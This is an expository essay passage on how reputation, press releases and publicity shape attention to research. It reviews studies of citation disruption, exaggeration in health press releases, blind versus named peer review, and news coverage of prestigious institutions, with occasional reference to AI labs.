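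The best reply to the objection is that benchmarks don't depend on reputation in this way. Every model gets the same questions, and in most tests the scoring doesn't depend on who built the model. Reputation also has little effect on estimates of compute, which rely on power capacity and financial filings. The same few companies lead on both measures, so the claim that the frontier labs build the most capable models doesn't rest on their reputation.

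A lab's record of building strong models is good evidence about its next model, but that doesn't make reputation a fair guide to importance in general. The record is weaker evidence about the lab's announcement of an enzyme or its assurance that a safety method works. A reporter who trusts all three equally is applying the record to work it doesn't cover.

### Getting noticed and changing a field

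Even a fair count of citations may not measure a paper's importance. In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, Chow and Poon separated how much attention a paper gets from how much it redirects later research. They were students at the University of Hong Kong when they wrote it, and they used 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021.

For attention, they counted citations in the first five years. For redirection, they used the disruption index, which in its usual form is

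D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers stopped citing the earlier work. A negative score means they mostly cite the paper together with the earlier work.

After adjustment, industry papers were about twice as likely as academic papers to be in the most-cited tenth (19.3% versus 9.4%). They were about a quarter less likely to be in the most disruptive tenth, the papers that most changed what other researchers cited (7.8% versus 10.3%). Papers by mixed teams had a 15.4% chance of being in the most-cited tenth and a 7.8% chance of being in the most disruptive tenth.

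Liang and colleagues found the opposite on disruption, with industry papers scoring 42% higher on average. The two analyses differ in ways that could matter. Liang and colleagues used conference papers and compared averages, which a few extreme papers can raise. Chow and Poon included journal articles and preprints, and looked only at the top tenth. Disruption scores tend to be close to zero, so a 42% difference may be small in absolute terms. Because the results conflict, disruption scores are weak evidence for either side.

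The index also has faults. A paper might have ten citations, eight of them from papers that don't cite its references, while ten other papers cite only those references. It would score (8 − 2)/20 = 0.3. Another might have 1,000 citations, 450 of them from papers that don't cite its references, while 1,000 other papers cite only those references. It would score (450 − 550)/2,000 = −0.05. The second looks less disruptive, although 450 papers built on it without citing its predecessors, compared with eight for the first. Chow and Poon warn that the index doesn't directly measure quality or novelty, and that their results don't establish causes.

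Industry's share of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers has also fallen, from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024, even as its share of notable models kept growing, according to Stanford HAI. Universities may now be doing more of the research that others build on, or companies may be putting less of their best work into papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code.

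If the second explanation is right, a count of papers understates what the companies do, which supports the view in one way. But an outside expert would also have little to examine, so the quick check would be much less informative. If the reporter learns nothing from the check, the chance for a top lab's announcement in the invented example stays at 20%.

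## The view that publicity decides, and what studies of press releases show

A famous lab usually has a press office, a budget for launches and contacts among reporters. According to the third view, these resources explain much of the apparent effect of its name. Reporters cover work that reaches them in a usable form, and rich institutions can afford to supply more of it. If this is right, good work from a famous institution should go unnoticed when nobody promotes it, and an obscure group with a skilled press officer should do well.

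The press release is the classic information subsidy. It puts the main claim in its first lines, explains the work in plain language and supplies quotations. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) examined health research releases from British and Dutch universities and found quotations in 99% of the British releases and 85% of the Dutch ones. Only about 7% of the resulting news stories in each country contained a new quotation from an outside expert, so most readers got no second opinion obtained by the reporter.

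Distributing press releases also costs money. Many science reporters look for stories on EurekAlert, a website run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Institutions pay to post releases there, and reporters can read some releases, along with the papers, before publication. A large company can also brief reporters directly, as OpenAI did in a press call about its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

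### Do releases bring coverage?

One of the larger comparisons comes from archaeology. In *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research*, Alex, Ji and Flad (2025) checked whether any of 15 US news outlets had reported each of 1,155 papers published in seven journals from 2015 to 2020. At least one outlet had covered 158 of the 224 papers with a press release on EurekAlert (71%) and 209 of the 931 without one (22%).

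Differences between journals probably explain some of that gap. The outlets covered 41 of 42 papers in *Nature* but only 45 of 224 in *Scientific Reports*, and the journals may also differ in how often their papers get a press release. Alex and colleagues therefore adjusted for the journal, the year, the region studied and whether the paper was about the Paleolithic, the earliest part of the Stone Age.

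They gave the result in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The raw odds of coverage were about 2.4 with a press release and 0.29 without one, a ratio of about eight. After the adjustments the ratio was about four, still enough to raise a paper's chance of coverage from 22% to roughly 55%.

The true effect of publicity could be larger, because the 931 papers "without a release" probably include some that a journal promoted in another way. All seven journals write their own press releases and don't depend on EurekAlert to reach reporters. Two of the five papers with the most news mentions worldwide were *Nature* papers with no EurekAlert release.

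Publicity doesn't explain all the differences in coverage. After the same adjustments, papers about archaeology in the United Kingdom had three times the odds of US coverage that papers about China or Taiwan had. Prestige doesn't explain this gap either, because the papers were grouped by where the finds were, not where the researchers worked. American reporters or their editors seem to have thought that some places would interest their readers more.

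One comparison rules out the institution's name as an explanation for differences in news coverage, because all the papers came from the neuroscience institute of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. For each paper, the institute's communications department did nothing, posted a summary on social media or issued a press release. INc-UAB's *Why do some Neuroscience studies make the news while others do not?* (2026) reports that only the papers with a press release got any news coverage, averaging 18 online stories each. Roser Bastida, the first author, concluded that studies without a release will probably go unnoticed, "no matter how relevant they may be".

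The institute is much less famous than Harvard or OpenAI, so a press release can evidently attract attention without a famous name behind it. In *Press Releases Shape Online Attention for Neuroscience Articles*, Bastida-Barau, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues looked back at 201 of the institute's papers and then ran an experiment with only 25. In the experiment, a release added about 70 points on average to a paper's Altmetric Attention Score, a weighted count of online mentions. However, the samples were small, and the department was measuring the value of its own work.

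### Do press offices just pick the better stories?

Press officers presumably promote the papers they expect reporters to like. Suppose reporters will cover 30 of 100 papers, with or without a press release. A press office issues releases for 20 papers, and because its staff are good at predicting what reporters will cover, 14 of the 20 are among those 30. Reporters then cover 14 of the 20 papers with a release (70%) and 16 of the 80 without one (20%). These percentages are almost the same as those from archaeology, even though the releases in this example had no effect.

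The adjustments for journal and topic remove only part of this problem, since two papers in the same journal can differ greatly in appeal. In Alex and colleagues' data, a *PNAS* paper about 14,400-year-old bread had a EurekAlert release and got 301 news mentions worldwide. Another *PNAS* paper, about a 5,000-year-old Chinese beer recipe, got 279 without a EurekAlert release, possibly because the topic was appealing enough to attract coverage on its own.

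Selection is a less convincing explanation of the Barcelona result, because the papers there without a press release got no coverage. If reporters had been finding stories themselves, they would probably have covered a few papers that even a skilled press office had overlooked.

The best test would be to choose at random which papers to promote. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* took a similar approach on social media, comparing ecology and conservation papers that scientists had tweeted about with control papers. It measured citations, not news coverage, so it can't settle the question about press releases. But it gives a reason to doubt that promotion caused the whole citation gap between the AI papers that the Twitter account AK shared and those it didn't.

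The evidence makes it likely that press releases bring coverage, but much of the fourfold figure from archaeology may be due to selection. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from publicity alone, because a release from a famous university might get more attention than the same release from an unknown one, and neither comparison tested this.

### Where exaggeration begins

Publicity can also affect how reporters describe a result. The best-known study of this is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). The researchers collected all 462 press releases about published health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles and the 668 national press stories they found about the same research. Coders then compared the wording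 of the articles, press releases and news stories.

They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the journal article, and looked for three kinds:

- **Advice.** The release tells readers to change their behavior more directly than the article does.
- **Cause.** A study finds that people who drink more wine have more cancer, and the release announces that wine causes cancer.
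- **Animals.** A study of mice or cells becomes a finding about people.

Exaggerated advice appeared in 40% of the releases for which the question arose. Of the releases about correlational studies, 33% exaggerated the causal claim. Of the releases about studies of animals, cells or simulations, 36% exaggerated what the study meant for people.

The news stories mostly followed the releases. When the release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. For causal claims the figures were 81% and 18%, and for animal studies 86% and 10%. The corresponding odds ratios were 6.5, 20 and 56. The odds ratio of 56 expresses the same difference as the 86% and 10%, which are odds of about six to one and one to nine. It is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211.

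This suggests that much of the exaggeration people blame on reporters was already in the press releases. It doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a reporter who never saw the release might have overstated the same journal article in the same way. But that seems unlikely to explain most of the pattern, because science reporters rely heavily on releases.

Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually help to draft press releases and approve them. In a Dutch example, researchers found that people in creative professions were less likely to have Parkinson's disease, but both the press release and the news stories presented creative work as protection against it. When a newspaper's fact-checker called, one of the researchers complained that the news had misreported her results.

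Exaggeration didn't clearly bring more coverage. At least one news story followed 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without it. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for animal studies. None of these differences was statistically significant. Universities that exaggerated more did not get noticeably more coverage either.

The success rate of press releases also ranged from 8% to 87% across the 20 universities. All of them belong to the Russell Group, an association of Britain's leading research universities, so even releases from respected universities often failed.

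### Do the findings hold up?

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, the same team (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) coded 534 press releases from *Nature*, *Science*, *The Lancet* and five other leading journals. The journals' releases exaggerated less often than the universities' had, with 23% exaggerating advice and 21% exaggerating causal claims. News stories were again more likely to exaggerate when the release did, with odds ratios of 2.4 for advice and 10.9 for causal claims.

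Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the 2014 study using 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 by the same 20 universities. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news stories held for causal claims and animal studies but not for advice. News stories exaggerated advice slightly less often when the release had done so, but the difference was not significant.

The failure probably has more to do with the definition of exaggerated advice than with reporters. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a careful press officer might add that people shouldn't eat too much of it. The coding counted this warning as exaggerated advice if the journal article hadn't mentioned it.

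Exaggeration about animal studies had also fallen, from 36% of the relevant releases to 21%. One likely reason, largely unrelated to hype, is that by 2014 many universities had signed an agreement to be more open about animal research. Some had apparently described it in human terms to avoid revealing that they kept laboratory animals.

The exception on coverage was *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news") by Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), which examined 129 releases from Dutch universities and medical centers. News stories followed 15 of the 21 releases that exaggerated a causal claim and 42 of the 85 that didn't. Exaggerated releases were therefore 1.45 times as likely to get coverage, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.04. The result is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one of those 15 releases had gone unreported.

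The table gives the main percentages from all four studies.

| Study and type of claim | Stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | Stories that exaggerated, after other releases | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues (2014), advice | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Sumner and colleagues (2014), cause | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
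| Sumner and colleagues (2014), animals | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |
| Sumner and colleagues (2016), advice | 46% | 25% | 34% | 53% |
| Sumner and colleagues (2016), cause | 80% | 26% | 66% | 49% |
| Bratton and colleagues (2019), advice | 49% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| Bratton and colleagues (2019), cause | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |
| Bratton and colleagues (2019), animals | 72% | 9% | 44% | 35% |
| Schat and colleagues (2018), cause | 92% | 6% | 71% | 49% |

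In all four studies, at least 80% of the stories exaggerated causal claims when the press release had done so, compared with at most 26% when it had not.

The evidence on coverage is less reassuring than the individual studies suggest. Exaggerated releases got more coverage in eight of the nine comparisons, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. For causal claims, simply adding up the releases from the 2014, 2016 and Dutch studies shows that 72 of 116 exaggerated releases (62%) got coverage, compared with 166 of 336 others (49%). Including the 2019 replication, which found almost no difference, would narrow the gap to about ten percentage points. A press officer would care about a gain of that size, and each of these studies was too small to detect it reliably. But the exaggerated releases may have got more coverage because they were about more interesting research.

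A much larger study suggests some benefit from strong language. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, analyzed more than 130,000 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Papers with more promotional language got more citations and more online media mentions. However, promotional language in an abstract isn't the same as a false causal claim in a press release, and scientists may use it more when they have found something important.

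### Can press offices correct the news?

If reporters copy what they are given, a more careful release should lead to more careful news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in a randomized trial with nine British press offices. The offices sent them drafts of health-related press releases, and 312 entered the analysis. The researchers assigned each draft at random to one of four groups:

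- For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence. A release about an observational study would say that wine "may" raise the risk of cancer.
- For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- The third group got both suggestions.
- The control group got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

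The press offices were free to refuse the suggestions, and often did. Many of the drafts were also already cautious, perhaps because offices that agreed to join such a trial had begun to change their habits. As a result, the final releases were similar across groups. For observational studies, 91% of the final main claims were suitably cautious in the groups that got suggestions about claims, compared with 82% in the other groups.

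Unsurprisingly, the news hardly differed. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories with the suggestions and 52% without them, a small but significant difference. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, and the difference was not significant.

Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their wording as issued. When a release's main claims matched the evidence, 67% of the news claims did too, compared with 39% when they didn't. An explicit statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of the stories that followed a release containing one, and in fewer than 1% of the others. These differences are much larger, but this comparison was not randomized, so the careful releases may have differed from the others in topic or in the quality of the research.

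The two sets of results fit together fairly well. If careful wording in releases causes the full difference of 28 percentage points in the news (67% versus 39%), the suggestions should have improved the news by about 2.5 points, because they made about nine more releases in every hundred careful. The improvement in the trial was two points, which a trial of this size can't distinguish from none.

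Careful wording didn't seem to reduce coverage. News stories followed 55% of the releases whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. Releases that went out with an explicit statement about cause and effect were covered more often than those without one (66% versus 52%), though press officers may have been more willing to add a caveat to a story they expected to succeed. The 2016 study, which combined university and journal releases, also found no loss of coverage from caveats. These results are the best available reason to think that exaggeration brings little or no extra coverage, even though the simple totals above suggest it brings some.

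Press offices may also respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, before and after the widely discussed 2014 study came out. The share of releases that overstated a correlation as a cause fell from 28% to 13%.

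The study may not account for all of the fall, because a similar analysis of releases from 2011 had found a rate of 19%. The 2014 figure may have been unusually high, in which case some of the fall was a return to normal. Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues calculated that the change in the releases should have reduced it only to about 22%, because some stories overstate a careful release and others tone down an exaggerated one.

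Consulting an outside expert may help reporters avoid exaggeration. Bossema and colleagues found that stories without a new quotation from an outside expert had 2.6 times the odds of exaggerating a causal claim. The experts may have corrected the reporters, or reporters who have time to call an expert may be more careful anyway.

### What carries over to AI companies

All of these studies concern archaeology, neuroscience or health, and nearly all the releases came from universities, medical centers and journals. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI companies that compares their announcements with the underlying research or measures how often the announcements lead to news coverage.

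*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21,773 items about the use of language models in health, including news stories, social media posts and press releases from research institutions. The discussion was generally positive and became more so between late 2022 and late 2024, but it rarely explained the risks thoroughly. The study did not match the press releases to papers or to the news stories that followed.

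In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) separated OpenAI's communications for the general public from those for academics to see how the company talks about ethics and safety. They did not study news coverage, but their collection of communications could be a starting point for a study of exaggeration.

The little evidence on how companies' material affects the news is mixed. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, found that coverage in three leading US newspapers was mostly cautious about AI, but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. *Limited corporate influence on social media news* (2025) examined whether news organizations' social media posts follow the topics companies tweet about. It covers companies in general, and its title indicates that their influence was limited.

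The finding most likely to apply to AI is that reporters state claims as strongly as their sources do. They have as little time to report on a new model as on a new drug, and probably less chance to check the claims.

Measuring exaggeration would be much harder. The health studies defined it as a claim stronger than the one in the peer-reviewed article. When a company publishes only a blog post, the announcement and the research report are the same document, so by this definition the company can't exaggerate. A researcher could compare the announcement with a technical report or preprint instead, as with Anthropic's enzyme system, but the company wrote that too. Peer review is an imperfect standard even in health research. Bratton and colleagues found in 2020 that about 40% of the journal articles based on correlational evidence already made causal claims.

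The results on coverage may not carry over either. About half of the universities' press releases got no news coverage, so a press officer might reasonably worry that one cautious sentence would keep a story out of the news. Reporters will cover a major new model from OpenAI or Anthropic anyway, so these companies seem to have even less coverage to lose by adding caveats. But they may still have investors and customers to impress, and they can reach millions of people without any reporter.

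Organizations that are critical of AI companies can also subsidize the news. In November 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained to NBC that the reporter's pay had come from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places journalists in newsrooms for several months to cover AI. Max Tani, Semafor's media editor, described the dispute in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025). A fellowship pays for a reporter's time but doesn't supply the text of a story, so it probably leaves the reporter more freedom than a press release does. It can still affect which stories the reporter has time to pursue.

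AI is also making publicity easier to produce. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used a detection program to estimate how much of the text in corporate press releases came from language models. The share rose sharply from early 2023 and was nearly a quarter by 2024, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI now*.

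This could reduce the advantage of rich institutions, since a small group can now produce a competent release without a press office. But the group still has to get reporters to read the release. If releases become so easy to write that reporters receive more than they can read, they may open the ones from institutions they know.

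## Does the same work get more attention under a famous name?

Identical work should get more attention under a famous name if reputation determines what gets noticed. If publicity determines it, the name should make no difference once publicity is equal. The view that reputation is a fair guide to quality makes a less definite prediction, that the name will matter little to experts who have read the work closely and more to people who have to guess at its quality. Most of the experiments that hold the work constant involve experts, specifically scientists who review papers for conferences and journals.

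### Reviewers who could see the names

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always let its reviewers see who wrote each paper. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested whether this affected the reviews. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see the authors' names and employers. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 received only three reviews.

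Seeing the names changed which papers reviewers favored, though the two groups gave about the same average score. Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the blinded reviewers' scores, then checked whether the other reviewers treated some papers better than that estimate predicted. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. "Famous" meant at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 papers in total. The top companies were Google (where Tomkins and Heavlin worked), Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook.

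If a paper has a 30% chance of a positive recommendation from one reviewer, these estimates imply that a famous author would raise that to 41%, a top university to 40% and a top company to 47%. The estimates are imprecise. For companies, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.4.

Names also affected which papers reviewers bid for before reviewing began. Reviewers who could see names bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who could not, and they favoured papers from top universities (odds ratio 1.13) and top companies (1.17). Choosing what to read is closer to a reporter's decision than reviewing is, and the effect here was much smaller than in the reviews. The bidding page listed the authors but put their employers behind a link, which may have weakened the effect.

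The bidding complicates the main result, because reviewers were more likely to get papers they had bid for. A reviewer who saw the names may have bid for a paper because they admired the author's earlier work, while a blinded reviewer bid for it because of its topic.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) argues that, under plausible conditions, the statistical test that Tomkins and colleagues used can find bias too often when none exists. One cause is measurement error. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), and noisy scores, like noisy citation counts, can make a real difference in quality look like an effect of the name.

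Earlier experiments, which Tomkins and colleagues review, gave mixed results. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who could or couldn't see the authors' identities. Showing the names made little difference for papers from the top and bottom institutions, but papers from the middle did better when reviewers could see them. In a notorious study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Nine went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them. But that study had no comparison group, and reviewers often disagree with each other. When a leading AI conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results implied that a second round of review would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers accepted in the first.

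### A Nobel laureate and a beginner

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the experiment measures the effect of an author's prestige, not an institution's. Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, and reviewers could not identify them by searching for it.

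The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith, some named Inoua, and most named no author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. The last two figures are not significantly different, so the famous name attracted reviewers, but the unknown name didn't clearly deter them.

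Huber and colleagues tested how an author's name affects judgment of the paper itself by comparing reviewers whose invitations had all left the author unnamed. Each reviewer then saw a manuscript with either one author's name or none. They returned 313 reports.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or a minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
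| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Compared with no name, the odds of avoiding a rejection were about 3.2 times as high with Smith's name and about half as high with Inoua's. These effects are much larger than those at WSDM. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the paper contained new information and that the data supported its conclusions.

This result is a problem for the view that reputation is a fair guide. Smith's record could be evidence of care in the parts of the work that a reviewer can't check, but a reviewer can check whether the conclusions follow from the data, and every reviewer read the same text.

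Inoua's name might have hurt the paper less in ordinary reviewing. Researchers who saw the name in the invitation before agreeing to review judged the paper less harshly than those who learned it later, and not significantly more harshly than reviewers who never saw an author's name. Smith's advantage remained when reviewers saw Smith's name in the invitation.

The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast between authors. Reviewers who saw no author's name were split almost evenly on whether to reject the paper, so a name could easily sway them. The difference would probably have been smaller for an obviously excellent or hopeless paper.

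### Tests at machine-learning conferences

The large machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but many let authors post their papers online before review, with names attached. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two computer science conferences held in 2021, and more than a third admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing.

The survey also measured attention more directly by asking reviewers whether they had already come across particular online papers outside the review process. They were more likely to have seen papers from top-ranked institutions, though they hadn't seen most of them. At the machine-learning conference ICML, reviewers had seen about 11% of papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of the rest. At a smaller conference on economics and computation, the figures were 22% and 18%.

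Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, used these online postings as a natural experiment. They examined more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers rate papers from 0 to 10. They ranked the authors' institutions on a ten-step prestige scale. Each step up was associated with a rating 0.050 points higher among papers that reviewers couldn't find online, and 0.071 points higher among papers they could. Over the whole scale, this difference adds up to about 0.19 points.

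Even that figure is probably too high, because authors choose whether to post their papers, and those who do tend to come from more prestigious institutions. Zhao and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound. When they ranked papers by the first author's institution instead of the average across authors, the difference in slope was smaller and no longer significant.

A small difference in ratings can matter when a decision is close. At ICLR, a senior researcher called an area chair decides whether to accept papers with mixed reviews. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 such papers from 2019 to 2025. Papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution had acceptance rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than other papers with the same scores. The gap was 3.4 points when the authors had posted the paper online before the decision,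 and 0.2 points when they hadn't.

The overall gap was small enough that a stricter test, which shuffled the institutional labels at random, couldn't distinguish it from chance. But Ibrahim and colleagues had planned in advance to repeat the analysis on the 2026 submissions, where the gap was 2.8 points and the same test did distinguish it from chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked whether the area chairs were making a mistake. If papers from less prestigious institutions had to meet a higher standard, the accepted ones should be better than average. They later received fewer citations than accepted papers from top institutions with the same scores. This somewhat supports the view that reputation is a fair guide, since the chairs may have been using names to make reasonable guesses. But prestige also attracts citations, and although Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier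 citations, they don't think the result vindicates the chairs. They add that double-blind review exists to stop people from using names this way, even when the guesses are accurate.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a true experiment, with AI models as the reviewers. They gave five models the same 600 submissions with different descriptions of the author, including a less established researcher and a senior one with over 100,000 citations. Four of the five rated the submissions 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as the senior researcher. This matters because AI-assisted reviewing is now widespread, but it is weaker evidence about how people behave.

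The effect of names seems to be largest for borderline papers, and arithmetic explains part of this. Doubling the odds of acceptance raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 98% chance only to 99%. So names can change more outcomes among borderline papers even if reviewers give them the same weight for every paper.

### What reaches the news

Reporters can ignore nearly every paper, while reviewers have to read and judge the ones they are assigned. The largest study of what reporters choose is *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, by Yang Yang, Tanya Tian, Brian Uzzi and Benjamin Jones. They matched 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019, across all fields of science, with mentions in more than 4,300 news outlets and on Twitter. The outlets covered 3.3% of the articles, and Twitter users mentioned 27.5%.

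The table shows how much of each total went to the 50 highest-ranked universities.

| | Share of the top 50 universities | Divided by their share of papers | Divided by their share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 21.3% | 1.00 | |
| Citations | 31.3% | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Mainstream coverage | 42.7% | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Twitter coverage | 30.5% | 1.43 | 0.97 |

Top-50 universities' share of mainstream coverage was twice their share of papers and about a third higher than their share of citations. A paper from one of these universities was about 2.75 times as likely to get mainstream coverage as a paper from elsewhere. On Twitter, their share of coverage almost exactly matched their share of citations.

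The 1.36 doesn't measure prestige bias. Reporters draw heavily on the most-cited papers, and the top universities may well produce more than 31% of those. In that case, some of the excess would appear even if reporters never looked at the university's name. But dividing by citations may also hide some bias, since prestige raises citations too.

Yang and colleagues ran a regression that adjusts for each paper's citations, novelty, field, journal and year, the team's size and gender mix, and the authors' career lengths and earlier citations. Higher-ranked universities still got more coverage. The gap between high and low ranks was about twice as large in mainstream outlets as on Twitter.

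The regression has no measure of press releases, so it can't separate the effect of a university's name from that of its press office. It also divides science into only 19 broad fields. A study on coffee and heart attacks might fall in the same field as one on an obscure enzyme, though reporters would find the first far more appealing. If top universities do more research on popular topics, the regression will attribute some of the resulting coverage to their rank.

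The estimate could also understate the effect of prestige. After similar adjustments, papers in the top 50 journals were almost seven times as likely as the average paper to get mainstream coverage. If a famous university's name helps its researchers get into those journals, as the experiments on reviewers suggest it might, then adjusting for the journal removes part of the name's effect on coverage.

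Yang and colleagues found that mainstream outlets' preference for top universities was somewhat weaker in coverage more than a year after publication. They suggest that reporters rely on an institution's prestige as a cue when a paper is new, and less so once its importance is clearer. The finding fits the view that reporters use names to make up for missing information, but it also fits the view that publicity explains the preference, because press offices promote papers when they come out.

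When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to outlets and accounts with larger audiences, both kinds of media favoured top universities more strongly, and Twitter looked more like the mainstream outlets. The papers the average person hears about therefore probably come from famous institutions more often than the table suggests.

The same data are also the best evidence for the second view. Papers in the top tenth by citations appeared in mainstream coverage at 3.8 times their normal rate, making them roughly five times as likely to be covered as other papers. This preference was stronger than the one for top universities. Uncited papers made up 27.3% of all papers but only 2.7% of those in the mainstream news. Both kinds of media also favored novel papers, again judged by unusual combinations of references.

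Reporters favored work that became highly cited even when they covered it soon after publication, before it had received most of its citations. They or their sources may be good at spotting important work early, though the coverage may also have caused some of the citations.

*Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* looked at 47 papers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that newspapers had covered in the 1990s. Papers from more prestigious universities got more newspaper articles, and the university's prestige predicted the number of articles much better than the journal's impact factor did. Only two of the ten most-covered papers held up in later research.

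Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage 'less likely to replicate'* (2023) reports that in psychology, a university's prestige had no association with whether its findings could be repeated, and that findings with more coverage were less reliable. In that field, at least, a reporter would be wrong to assume that famous universities are more reliable.

Reporters choose some studies for reasons that have little to do with famous names or the importance of the work. According to *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, newspapers preferred the first study of a question to later ones, even though later research confirmed only 34% of the first studies they covered and 56% of the follow-ups. They also favored studies of risks that readers could do something about, and never covered a first study that found no effect.

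### Experiments on journalists and readers

The most direct test of journalists found that a university's name had no effect on how they rated research. *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?* (Bottesini et al., 2023) asked 181 science journalists to rate the trustworthiness and newsworthiness of invented psychology studies from short descriptions. The descriptions varied in the prestige of the researcher's university, the number of participants and two other features. The university's prestige affected neither rating, while a larger sample raised both by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale.

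These journalists were probably more careful than most. *How do science journalists decide whether a psychology study is worth covering?*, from The Journalist's Resource, explains that they came from the professional network of Christie Aschwanden, a journalist who has written extensively about failures to replicate psychology findings. Bottesini and colleagues suspected that people in that network would know more than usual about weak research methods. The descriptions also stated the sample size, which gave the journalists a better basis for judging the study than the institution's name.

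When asked what they normally consider, many of these journalists mentioned the journal's prestige. This agrees with Alice Fleerackers's interviews. She says in the University of Amsterdam's *The hidden cost of reputation driven science reporting* (2025) that some journalists avoid every journal they don't know. Reporters may judge prestige by the journal's name more than the university's.

A much larger experiment on scientists as readers also found little effect of institutional prestige. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had 4,147 scientists in six fields, none of them computer science, rate an abstract. Scientists in the same field read the same abstract, attributed to authors at a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one elsewhere. Any average effect on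 the ratings was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a 16-point scale.

Nielsen and colleagues also asked the scientists whether they would open the full paper, which is a better measure of attention. They again found no consistent effect, though these estimates were less precise. In one of the experiment's few significant results, political scientists were less likely to choose an abstract for a conference when it came from the high-status university, which is evidence against the first view.

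These results may be consistent with the laureate experiment. An unfamiliar researcher at a famous university is much less impressive than Vernon Smith, and rating an abstract in a survey has no consequences. Nielsen and colleagues also note that they told people to read the abstract carefully. In real life, a scientist might see the university's name and not read the abstract at all. The experiment on journalists has the same limitation.

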